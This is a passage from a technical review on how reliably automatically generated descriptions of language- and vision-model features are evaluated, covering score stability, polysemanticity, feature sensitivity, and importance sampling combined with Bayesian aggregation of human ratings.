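Even without random controls, a researcher can ask whether an explanation would come out the same a second time. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this for features in two newer models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. A language model described each feature from up to ten strongly activating passages, and another model scored the description. The study aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing at a time:

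- the text collection (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub);
- the random draw of ten passages from a feature's top hundred, with five draws;
- the model that wrote the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording, with three paraphrases of every description.

They used four common scores. *Simulation* measures the correlation between the scoring model's predictions of the feature's activations and the actual activations. *Detection* measures how well the model separates passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. *Fuzzing* measures how well the model classifies whether marked words are the ones that activate the feature. *Purity* measures how consistently the strongest activations contain the described concept.

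To judge reliability they calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

If every feature got the same score each time, the result would be 1. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor, and values of 0.75 or higher good. Estimates can be slightly negative when there is no consistency. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

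| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description had little effect on the consistency of the scores, except for fuzzing, but changing the text collection or the sample drawn from it removed most of that consistency. Fuzzing had poor consistency in every row. Heap and colleagues used it as their main score, which is a reason for caution about any single feature in their study, but less so about their averages over a hundred features.

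The low values for random draws are perhaps the most surprising, because all five draws came from the same feature, the same collection and the same top hundred passages. The average simulation score for a whole draw ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, with the five draws in the same order on both models. Since the two models have no features in common, something about each draw seems to have raised or lowered the scores of all features together. This may partly explain the low values, because such a shift lowers the intraclass correlation for draws even though it wouldn't change which features look best.

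But the rankings were unstable too. The researchers listed the ten features with the highest explanation scores on each draw and compared the lists. Two random lists of ten from about 240 features share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the overlap between draws was slightly below chance on both models, and for detection and purity it was at most about twice chance. Fuzzing reached 4.5 to 6 times chance, which is still only two or three shared features out of ten. After rewording, by contrast, about nine of Pythia's ten best features by detection stayed the same. Someone who used one draw to pick the ten best-explained features for further study would probably have picked almost entirely different ones using another.

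Small test sets must be part of the cause. The detection score is based on ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, so a score of 0.65 means 13 of 20 answers were right, and changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. Larger test sets would take more resources but should make the scores steadier.

### Descriptions that sound alike

Checking whether a feature's descriptions agree can fail to show that the feature is unreliable. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the description hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used for scoring.

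The standard measure of similarity between descriptions also overstates how similar they are. For that algebra feature it was 0.96, where 1 means identical. It was still 0.81 for an Apertus feature described as titles and headings on the Pile, the end of a phrase on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. These have about as little in common as the song titles and historical events of neuron 221. Since unrelated descriptions can score 0.81, an average of 0.84 across collections does not show that a feature's meaning stays the same.

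A description can also change for good reasons. One Pythia feature seemed to detect bacteria on the Pile, diseases on Wikipedia, and computer viruses in code. A reader who sees all three can guess that it responds to infection in a broad sense, and its simulation scores stayed fairly steady across the collections. Another feature might respond to a subject that is missing from some collections. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that low consistency between collections may reflect such specialisation. They argue that specialisation can't fully explain it, because consistency was also poor between the Pile and C4, which they treat as two collections of general web text. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since the Pile is a mixture of different sources. The random draws are better evidence of noise, because the collection stayed the same.

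### A check for stability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *stability check* for conclusions drawn from explanation scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one thing, preferably the random draw, because it is the easiest to repeat and was often the least stable. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The researcher should also report the text collection, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the explaining model and its version, and at least one measure of stability.

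In the study's data, the choices that this check covers mattered more than the autoencoder's design, which accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in any score. Papers often use such scores to argue that one design is better than another, but a difference measured on one collection with one draw is weak support for that. The study used a single scoring model and examined one layer of each model, so the shares could differ for other scoring models or layers.

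The threshold for overlap looks too lenient. With 240 features, two lists of ten that overlap at twice the chance level share 0.8 features on average, so the scores could pass that part of the check even if more than nine of the ten top features changed. That may be tolerable for someone who only needs averages over many features, but an auditor who plans to rely on particular features should require much more overlap, perhaps at least half of the list.

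A description can also pass the check and still be wrong. Two annotators reading neuron 221's top Quora questions would probably have agreed on "song titles" as the description each time, and only the other collections revealed the problem.

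## Language-model features read beyond their strongest activations

A neuron can seem to have one meaning even within a single text collection. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL and listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 as possibly *monosemantic* (responding to only one concept). In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues later gave the same neuron several unrelated descriptions, including numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and "a" or "an" before a noun. They call the false appearance of a single meaning an "illusion of monosemanticity".

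### From 1,000 excerpts to five descriptions

PRISM reads further down the ranking than a top-ten list does, and it sorts the examples into groups before anyone describes them. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on web text cut into excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. Divide the top 1% of excerpts into 1,000 narrow bands by rank and take one excerpt from each band.
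2. Turn each excerpt into an embedding with a separate model, and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the excerpts into five groups of similar texts.
3. Show a language model the 20 excerpts in each group that activate the neuron most strongly, with the most active words marked, and have it describe what they share.
4. Have the language model write ten new texts that fit each description, and compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts.

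This would help with the spam filter whose highest scores nearly all went to pill advertisements. If the filter had scored 100,000 emails, the top 1% would be 1,000 emails, about three quarters of them fake invoices. Clustering would probably put the invoices in their own group, with their own description.

In the last step, a description's score is the chance that a text written to fit it activates the neuron more than a random text does. A useless description should therefore score about 0.5. The table gives averages for 60 randomly chosen neurons in layers 0, 20 and 40 of GPT-2 XL, so they aren't a test of neuron 3815 itself.

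| Source of the descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of excerpts | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Middle two quarters | about 0.7 | about 0.55 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Control: random excerpts in random groups | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Control: descriptions of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64 on the same test. That score isn't directly comparable with PRISM's 0.85, which counts only the best of five descriptions. Five descriptions borrowed from other neurons reach 0.65 when scored the same way, so PRISM improves on this control by a large margin. Taken one at a time, PRISM's descriptions also score 0.65, which is no improvement on OpenAI's, but one of the five usually fits well.

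The other four descriptions matter more for deciding whether a neuron has several meanings. Their average score, inferred from the table, is about 0.60, compared with about 0.5 in both controls, so they seem to contain a little information. Even if all five descriptions scored well, they would show several meanings only if they differed from one another. A neuron that responds to units of time, for example, could get five good descriptions that all mention time.

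PRISM therefore also measures how similar a neuron's five descriptions are. Kopf and colleagues compared this with the similarity of descriptions from different neurons. Descriptions of the same neuron were usually more alike, but in Llama 3.1 8B the difference often nearly disappeared. This could mean that each Llama neuron responds to several very different things, or that many of the descriptions were wrong. The latter seems likely, since their average score was only 0.52.

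PRISM did worse on features from sparse autoencoders. For Gemma 2 2B, the best of five descriptions scored 0.54 on average, and the average across all five was 0.43, which is below chance. The scoring method may partly explain this. Under the paper's definition, a tie counts against the description, and ties at zero may be common because these features are completely inactive on most text.

### Limits of clustering the top 1%

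PRISM still uses only the top 1% of excerpts. The second row of the table is weak evidence that going further makes no difference, because the third step always picks the 20 strongest excerpts in each group. Even descriptions drawn from the top quarter therefore come from near its upper end. A concept that appears only among weaker activations could still go unnoticed.

K-means also always returns five groups, whether a neuron responds to one concept or twelve. It groups excerpts by their overall content, which may have little to do with what activated the neuron. For example, a neuron that detects the word "a" would be active in recipes, match reports and court judgments, and PRISM might describe it as responding to food, sport and law. The fourth step should catch some of these mistakes, because a new text about food would activate the neuron no more than any other text containing "a".

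The controls also don't include random directions, which were the most important comparison for BERT. PRISM's results therefore support the descriptions but don't show that a neuron is more meaningful than any other direction.

A newer method, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), lets the number of meanings vary. It has a language model list everything that a neuron's strongest examples might have in common, split the list into separate conditions, and cluster those. *NeuronScope* found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting each description several times, with feedback on how well it predicted activations, improved the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10. But the method also starts from the highest activations, so its counts cover only the meanings that appear there.

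### Weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues examined a few features over their whole range of activation. One feature's strongest examples nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers took about 1,000 of its activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how closely each text related to the bridge, from 0 for unrelated to 3 for an exact match, with 1 and 2 for looser connections.

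The strongest activations got high grades, and the grades fell as activation weakened. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, weaker examples included other San Francisco landmarks, as well as similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. A feature for transit infrastructure responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The researchers chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature's grades may fall sooner.

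A curve of grades against activation shows how far down the ranking a description holds, whereas a top-20 list shows only one end of the curve. The curve doesn't explain why the grades fall. Weak activations may be mostly noise, caused by interference from features with overlapping directions or by flaws in the autoencoder. They may also occur when the model is less certain that the concept is present. Or they may represent something the description misses, because the feature covers related ideas or the description was slightly wrong from the start.

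The evidence is mixed on whether weak activations are meaningful. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder much less accurate. In GPT-2 XL, descriptions written from the bottom quarter of activations did no better than PRISM's controls. But the San Francisco landmarks are related topics, and the weaker activations of ResNet-50's snow neuron also had a clear subject, dogs. How much weaker activations mean probably differs between features, and between the middle and the bottom of one feature's range.

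In a system that acts only on activations above a threshold, raising the threshold will remove mostly false flags if the weak activations are doubtful cases of the same concept. If they are a second concept, it will remove most examples of that concept and leave the developer unaware of it.

Grades can't distinguish noise from examples of an unrelated second concept, because any text that has nothing to do with the bridge gets a 0. To tell these apart, someone has to read the low-graded texts together, without knowing the description, and see whether they have anything in common. The reader should also get sets of random texts, as the BERT annotators did.

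### Which examples to describe

An alternative is to write the description from examples of all strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two approaches by testing each description on 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it was inactive. Descriptions from the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations, while those from the whole range tended to be too broad. Testing on only the strongest passages would have hidden the missed activations, and the paper criticises other evaluations for doing this.

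Some researchers now routinely sample the whole range of activations. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic descriptions fail, uses stratified sampling: it divides each feature's active passages into four groups by activation strength and draws five from each. If the groups are the same size, the 20 passages roughly reflect how activation strengths are distributed across all the feature's active passages. Dividing the range into equal steps of activation would overrepresent strong activations, because the top step usually contains very few passages.

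Suppose that a second concept makes up 10% of a feature's active passages and appears only in the weakest quarter, where it makes up 40%. Five passages drawn at random from that quarter would all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Twenty drawn at random from the whole range, without dividing it into quarters, would miss it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the top 20 would always miss it. Twenty passages are still too few for rare concepts. Clustering the 20 passages first, as PRISM does with its 1,000, might avoid the vague descriptions that come from summarising them all at once.

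### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

A researcher can also test a description by choosing inputs that could disprove it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this for features of Llama 3.1 8B, using automatic descriptions from Neuronpedia. They found more than 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee across 32 autoencoders, one for each layer of the model, with about 32,000 features each.

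Three of these features have the same description, "references to coffee", but respond differently to the same passage about coffee. The one in layer 29 also responds to "coffin", apparently because it detects the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues checked this by suppressing the feature while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, while the modified one could still write about funerals but used words like "casket" instead.

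Similar descriptions were also poor guides to which words the features responded to. In layer 27, one feature was described as detecting "coffee experiences and related cultural practices" and another as detecting "coffee and its cultural significance". Both responded to "arabica" and "roastery", but only the first responded to "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". A third feature in that layer, described as "words related to coffee", responded to only two of the test's coffee terms, "frappuccino" and "arabica".

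Ronge and colleagues then took five coffee features from layer 18 and chose ten words or phrases to suit each feature's description. "Pinot Noir" was chosen for a feature described as responding to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", and "WiFi" for one described as responding to café culture. If the descriptions distinguished the features, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list. Only two were, and chance alone would give one. The supposed wine and coffee feature did not respond to "coffee" by itself but did respond to "cup of coffee", "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", so it seems to detect the wording around a drink rather than the drink itself.

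A feature in layer 15 is a more extreme case. Its description is about climate change and its impacts, but it is active on 97% of all tokens. Its strongest examples may well concern climate change, and a reader who saw only those would have no reason to suspect that it is active almost everywhere. An auditor should check the share of tokens on which a feature is active before reading any examples, since computing it takes only machine time.

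The coffin test works because "coffin" separates two explanations, the drink and the letters, that fit the usual examples equally well. People probably write about coffee much more often than about coffins, so a list of top examples could easily include only uses of "coffee". But someone has to think of the right word to try, which is harder when a feature's real meaning is further from its description.

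Ronge and colleagues offer their cases as warnings, not as an estimate of how often descriptions fail. They also describe features that behave as expected, including one for regret and sadness and one for lists. Many of their tests used single words or very short phrases, which may be a poor test of features that depend on a longer context. Still, an auditor who wants to monitor a model for a particular concept shouldn't choose a feature by its description alone.

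### New texts that should activate a feature

Features can fail to respond to things they should, in addition to the false responses seen in the coffee study. A list of active examples can't reveal these failures, and Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring them. As a basic check, they fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one on average in each language.

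In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to test thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it: the ten with the strongest activations and five drawn at random, with stronger passages more likely to be drawn. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts, and the feature's *sensitivity* is the share of those texts that activated it. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

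The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some low scores must be due to chance. But if every feature responded to 86% of such texts, roughly the average for autoencoders of this size, only about 10 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less, and almost certainly none would score 0.2 or less.

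Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. Human judges checked this by comparing new texts with a feature's active passages, without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the active passages, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the features rather than the texts.

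One known cause is *feature absorption*. If an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training can leave the mathematics feature inactive on algebra, because activating only the algebra feature keeps the number of active features low. This may partly explain why larger autoencoders did worse. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Someone who used the mathematics feature to find mathematical texts would miss algebra, even though all its top examples would be about mathematics.

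Sensitivity resembles recall, but it is measured on new texts that imitate examples the researchers already have. If the spam filter were a feature and its top examples were pill advertisements, GPT-4.1-mini would write more pill advertisements and the filter would flag them. Its sensitivity would be close to 1, but the test would never reveal the invoices. The test can show that a feature misses some texts that fit the concept in its examples. Concepts that the top examples leave out can be found by sampling from the whole range of activations.

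Tian and colleagues also had to exclude many features. Some were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and others stopped responding when their passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. In the largest autoencoders, these two filters removed 79% of features. Rare features and those that need a long context remain largely untested.

### Putting high, medium and low examples in order

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, test whether a description predicts how strongly a feature responds. They give a language model the description and three passages, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ask it to rank the passages by activation without showing it the values. Random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six.

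They argue that common tests can miss a second meaning. For example, a feature might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles but be active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no active ones. On such a sample, a judge who answers "inactive" every time gets a perfect score, and the test doesn't reveal that a description mentioning only Socrates leaves out Los Angeles. Many yes-or-no tests, including the detection score described earlier, avoid this by deliberately including active passages, but they still treat weak and strong activations the same.

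Other tests require a predicted strength on a scale from zero to the feature's maximum. One unusually strong activation can make such a scale too coarse. If the maximum is 100 and nearly all other activations are below 10, almost all activations fall on the lowest step of a scale with ten equal steps. Ordering three passages avoids this problem because it uses only their ranks.

Suppose a description of the spam filter says "pill advertisements", and the judge sees a pill advertisement, a fake invoice and an ordinary email. The judge can put the advertisement first but has to guess the order of the other two, so it gets the full order right only half the time. The same description would score nearly perfectly on a yes-or-no test that compared top-scoring emails with ordinary ones.

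Zhang and Wang checked their ordering test on 80 artificial features with known rules. For each feature, they wrote a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium cases. Ordering gave the correct description the better score for all 80 features. Predicting strength on a scale did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests for at most 22. The yes-or-no tests were bound to do poorly because both descriptions identify the same passages as active. The experiment shows that ordering uses information the other tests discard, but it doesn't show how often real descriptions contain this kind of mistake.

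They then applied the test to more than 600 autoencoders. In each, they compared the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation with the rest. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter and 64.1% for the others. Zhang and Wang conclude that the features that matter most are the least likely to have a single meaning. The difference is small on average, but on six autoencoders it ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points depending on which models wrote and judged the descriptions. The most active features did worse on average in every combination.

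A feature can score low without having several meanings, because the description may be poor or the strength of the response may depend on details that no short description would mention. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their test measures how well a description predicts activations and can't be used to count a feature's concepts. An auditor who gets a low score should read the passages that the judge put in the wrong place, where a missing concept is most likely to appear.

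The descriptions in this study still come from each feature's 20 strongest passages. According to the paper's appendix, the next 20 form the high group, and the 20 after those seem to form the medium group. If so, the medium passages for a feature active in 1,000 passages would rank 41st to 60th, within the top 6%. Drawing the medium passages from the middle of the ranking would make the test harder and better suited to the method's purpose.

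Another problem is that the test can exclude rare features. A feature needs at least 80 active passages to be included, and the paper's typical settings search only 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each, or about 26,000 tokens. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature would be active on about three of those tokens. Finding 80 active passages for it would take at least 800,000 tokens.

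## Which images to label, and how to combine unreliable ratings

Language models did most of the labelling in the studies of language-model features. For image models, researchers often pay people to do it, so they have to decide which images are worth paying to label. They usually choose the highest-ranked ones. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that this tests only part of what a description implies. If "snow" is the right description of a neuron, the neuron should be active on most images of snow, and the top images can't show whether it is.

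### One number with two names

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 images in a collection of 10,000:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Inactive | 810 | 9,090 | 9,900 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

An auditor using the neuron as a snow detector treats snow as the truth and the activation as a prediction. Precision is then 90%, because 90 of the 100 images that activate the neuron show snow, and recall is 10%, because the neuron is active on 90 of the 900 snowy images. A researcher testing the description "snow" instead treats the activation as the truth and the description as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. The 810 snowy images on which the neuron is inactive then count as false alarms rather than misses, so precision is 10% and recall is 90%.

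Both views give the same numbers, with the names swapped. In the paper that introduced the pets neuron, Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice between the two views arbitrary. They add that published studies have chosen differently, so "precision" in one paper can mean "recall" in another. The safest way to tell which is meant is to check the denominator.

Raters who see only images that activate the neuron can estimate what share of those images show snow (90%), but not what share of snowy images activate the neuron (10%). They would give the label "snow" an excellent score, although the neuron may detect something narrower, such as ski slopes.

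### Measures that fail when labels are wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. They started with labels known to be correct and damaged them in two ways. One test removed the label from a random half of the images that had it, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other doubled the number of labelled images by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over eight sets of neurons from vision and language models.

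| Measure | Labels halved | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that have the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Share of images with the concept that are active | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation, half top images and half random | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all images | 99% | 99.9% |

Adding labels can never lower the share of active images that have the concept, which is why the top images alone couldn't rule out "animal" for the pets neuron. Accuracy does badly because most images neither have the concept nor activate the neuron, so agreement on those images dominates the score. Only five measures passed both tests. One of them, correlation, was also the best at picking the right description for neurons whose function was already known.

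The fourth row shows what can happen when someone tries to fix a top-k list by adding a random sample. In this test, 25 images came from the top 0.2% of the ranking and 25 from the whole collection, so the top images supplied half of the evidence although they were only one image in 500. Drawing them more often is a problem only if they are then counted as random draws from the whole collection.

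Tests on generated examples tend to make the opposite error: they don't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets, generated texts about dogs will activate it as strongly as texts about pets in general, so the description "dogs" will score as well as "pets". PRISM's score, which compares texts written to fit a description with random ones, should have the same weakness.

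### Correlation and rare concepts

Write a for a neuron's activation on an image and c for the label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Subtract the average from each and divide by the standard deviation, and call the results ā and c̄. The correlation over N images is the average of their products:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

The measure is close to 1 if the neuron is strongly active on the images with the concept and equally inactive on all the others. Swapping a and c doesn't change its value, which removes the confusion over precision and recall.

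Computing the activations takes almost no effort, but people have to supply the labels. *Beyond Top Activations* used a collection of 50,000 images. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, the standardized label c̄ is about 31.6 for the 50 images that have it and −0.03 for the rest. At the same activation, an image with the concept therefore counts about 1,000 times as much toward the correlation as one without. A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of the 50, in which case every label is zero and the correlation can't be calculated. If the sample contains one, the correlation depends almost entirely on how strongly that image activates the neuron.

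### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Suppose we want the average of some quantity h(x) over a collection in which each image has probability p(x) = 1/N. We draw n images with other probabilities q(x) and multiply each result by p/q:

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

On average this gives the right answer, because each image turns up with probability q and the q cancels:

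$$\sum_x q(x)\,h(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

The only condition is that q must be above zero wherever h is not zero, because there is no way to correct for an image that can never be drawn.

Suppose 50 of 50,000 images, or 0.1%, show a violin. A small model puts 1,000 images in a "likely" pile, which contains 40 of the violins. The other 10 are among the remaining 49,000. We make 200 draws, choosing between the two piles with equal probability each time. About 100 draws come from the likely pile and include about 4 violins. The other 100 will probably include none.

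Without a correction, we would conclude that 2% of images show violins, which is 20 times the true share. The correction gives each image from the likely pile a weight of 0.04 and each image from the other pile a weight of 1.96. The four violins we found contribute 0.16 in total, and dividing by 200 gives an estimate of 0.08%. This is slightly too low because we missed all 10 hidden violins. About one time in 50, we would draw one of them, and its large weight would push the estimate above 1%. Researchers usually do the study only once, so they can't rely on these errors balancing out over many repetitions.

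The best choice of q is the one that makes such jumps small. The variance of a single weighted draw is

$$\sum_x \frac{h(x)^2\,p(x)^2}{q(x)} - \Big(\sum_x h(x)\,p(x)\Big)^2$$

and only the first term depends on q. That term is the average, under q, of the square of |h|p/q. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the term is at least (Σ|h|p)². It reaches this minimum when |h|p/q is the same for every image, which means

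$$q(x) \propto |h(x)|\,p(x)$$

In words, we should draw an image in proportion to how much it contributes to the total.

For the correlation, h is the product of ā and c̄, so the ideal is to draw each image in proportion to |ā·c̄|. But c̄ is what the raters are supposed to tell us. *Beyond Top Activations* replaces it with a guess ĉ from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and mixes in some uniform sampling:

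$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,\frac{|\bar a_i\,\hat c_i|}{\sum_k |\bar a_k\,\hat c_k|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N}$$

The uniform part guarantees that every image can be drawn, however SigLIP scores it. It also limits the weights, since q is never below a fifth of p, so no image can count for more than five ordinary draws. In simulations, adding it reduced the error by around 10%. The average and spread of the labels, which go into c̄, also have to be estimated from the labelled images, so the final correlation is only approximately unbiased.

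### When the cheap model guesses badly

The savings depend on how well the guide, here SigLIP, recognises a neuron's concept. *Beyond Top Activations* groups the 2,048 neurons of one ResNet-50 layer by SigLIP's AUC, the chance that it gives a random image with the concept a higher score than a random image without it. The last two columns give the average relative error of the correlation estimated using 180 images per neuron.

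| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Random sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

A good guide cuts the error more than sevenfold, while one barely better than chance reduces it only slightly. SigLIP recognises most of the image concepts almost perfectly, so it should work well as a guide for auditing image models. But a cheap model may not recognise something like veiled threats in text, where an auditor would most want help finding examples.

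If no guide is available, the researchers suggest drawing images in proportion to the squared activation ā², again with 20% uniform sampling. This uses the neuron's own activation as the guess for c̄. In simulations, it worked much better than random sampling but worse than using SigLIP. Its weakness in the snow example is that it would find the 810 snowy images on which the neuron is inactive mostly through the uniform 20%.

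### How much it saves

*Beyond Top Activations* estimates that guided sampling requires about 13 times fewer images, and that a better way of combining ratings requires about 3 times fewer ratings per image. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold. The researchers paid $2,160 to test 1,000 neuron-description pairs, compared with an estimated $90,000 for random sampling with majority votes.

An earlier, 2025 version of the study reported savings of about 30 times and 5 times, and a drop in cost from $108,000 to $720. It used 90 images per pair and two raters per image, while the published version uses 180 and three. The savings are not in doubt, but their size depends on how rare the concepts are, how often raters err and how accurate the answer has to be, so an auditor shouldn't budget for a saving of exactly 40 times.

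The estimates are still rough. Based on a trial with known labels, the researchers expected each correlation to be off by about 20% on average, or 25% without using SigLIP to help combine the ratings. That is accurate enough to compare methods over a hundred neurons, but less suited to choosing between two similar descriptions of one neuron.

### Why two votes out of three can be weak evidence

The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task showed a description and 15 images, and raters ticked the images that fitted the description. A task paid 5 cents and took about 15 seconds. Raters were wrong about 23% of the time, judged against the labels that came with the images.

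Even much better raters would have trouble with rare concepts. Suppose raters are wrong 13% of the time and the concept is present in 1% of images. Among 10,000 images, a rater will say yes to 87 of the 100 that have the concept and to 1,287 of the 9,900 that don't. A single yes is therefore right only about 6% of the time.

Bayes' rule shows what further ratings add. Let π be the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked (the *prior*) and η the raters' error rate. If raters err independently, then

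$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes votes}\,-\,\text{no votes}}$$

At an error rate of 13%, each yes multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and each no divides them by the same amount. If an image gets two yeses and one no, the no cancels one yes, so the odds are the same as after a single yes.

| Yes votes out of 3 | 13% error, 1% prior | 23% error, 5% prior | Majority vote |
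|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.1% | absent |
| 1 | 0.15% | 1.5% | absent |
| 2 | 6% | 15% | present |
| 3 | 75% | 66% | present |

The third column uses the study's error rate and the prior the researchers used when they assigned the same prior to every image. Majority voting treats split and unanimous votes alike. Of the 10,000 images, it would correctly label about 95 as having the concept and wrongly label about 460, so five in six of its positives would be wrong. Requiring a unanimous vote would leave about 66 correct positives and 22 wrong ones, but miss a third of the real cases. The Bayesian method avoids choosing between these rules by using the probability as the label, so an image with two votes counts as 0.06 of a positive.

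This made less difference to correlation estimates than the table suggests. In the 2025 version, the Bayesian method with the same prior for every image did only about as well as majority voting. Guided sampling probably explains part of this, because it fills the sample with images that are likely to have the concept, so false positives no longer outnumber true positives so heavily. Changing the prior also mostly rescales the labels, and rescaling doesn't change a correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that any prior from 2% to 20% worked well. The prior matters more for deciding whether a particular image has the concept. With the study's error rate, moving the prior from 2% to 20% raises the probability after a two-to-one vote from 6% to 46%.

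Most of the gain came from giving each image its own prior, based on SigLIP's estimate. If SigLIP gives an image a 30% chance of showing a violin, two yes votes out of three raise this to 59%, but the same votes raise a 1% chance to only 3%. SigLIP's estimates alone did as well as combining them with about 100 human ratings per pair, or using about 800 ratings per pair without SigLIP. The researchers therefore recommend using SigLIP alone for budgets below 100 ratings per pair, combining it with human ratings between 100 and 1,000, and using human ratings alone above that.

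### Raters tend to make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that raters err independently. If an image is blurred, or shows a viola, several raters may make the same mistake, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems.

The study's own figures allow a test. The researchers report Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two raters who each err independently with probability η agree with probability 1 − 2η(1 − η). If half of the images have the concept, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa works out as

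$$\kappa = (1-2\eta)^2$$

Kappa is lower for any other share of images with the concept. So if raters err independently 23% of the time, kappa can't exceed 0.54², or about 0.29. It was 0.395 in the trial with known labels, so the raters must have shared some of their errors.

Some of those errors may not be the raters' fault. The researchers acknowledge that the reference labels contain mistakes and ambiguous cases, and when three raters all disagree with a wrong label, they are counted as three people making the same error. Either way, the formula overestimates how reliable unanimous ratings are.

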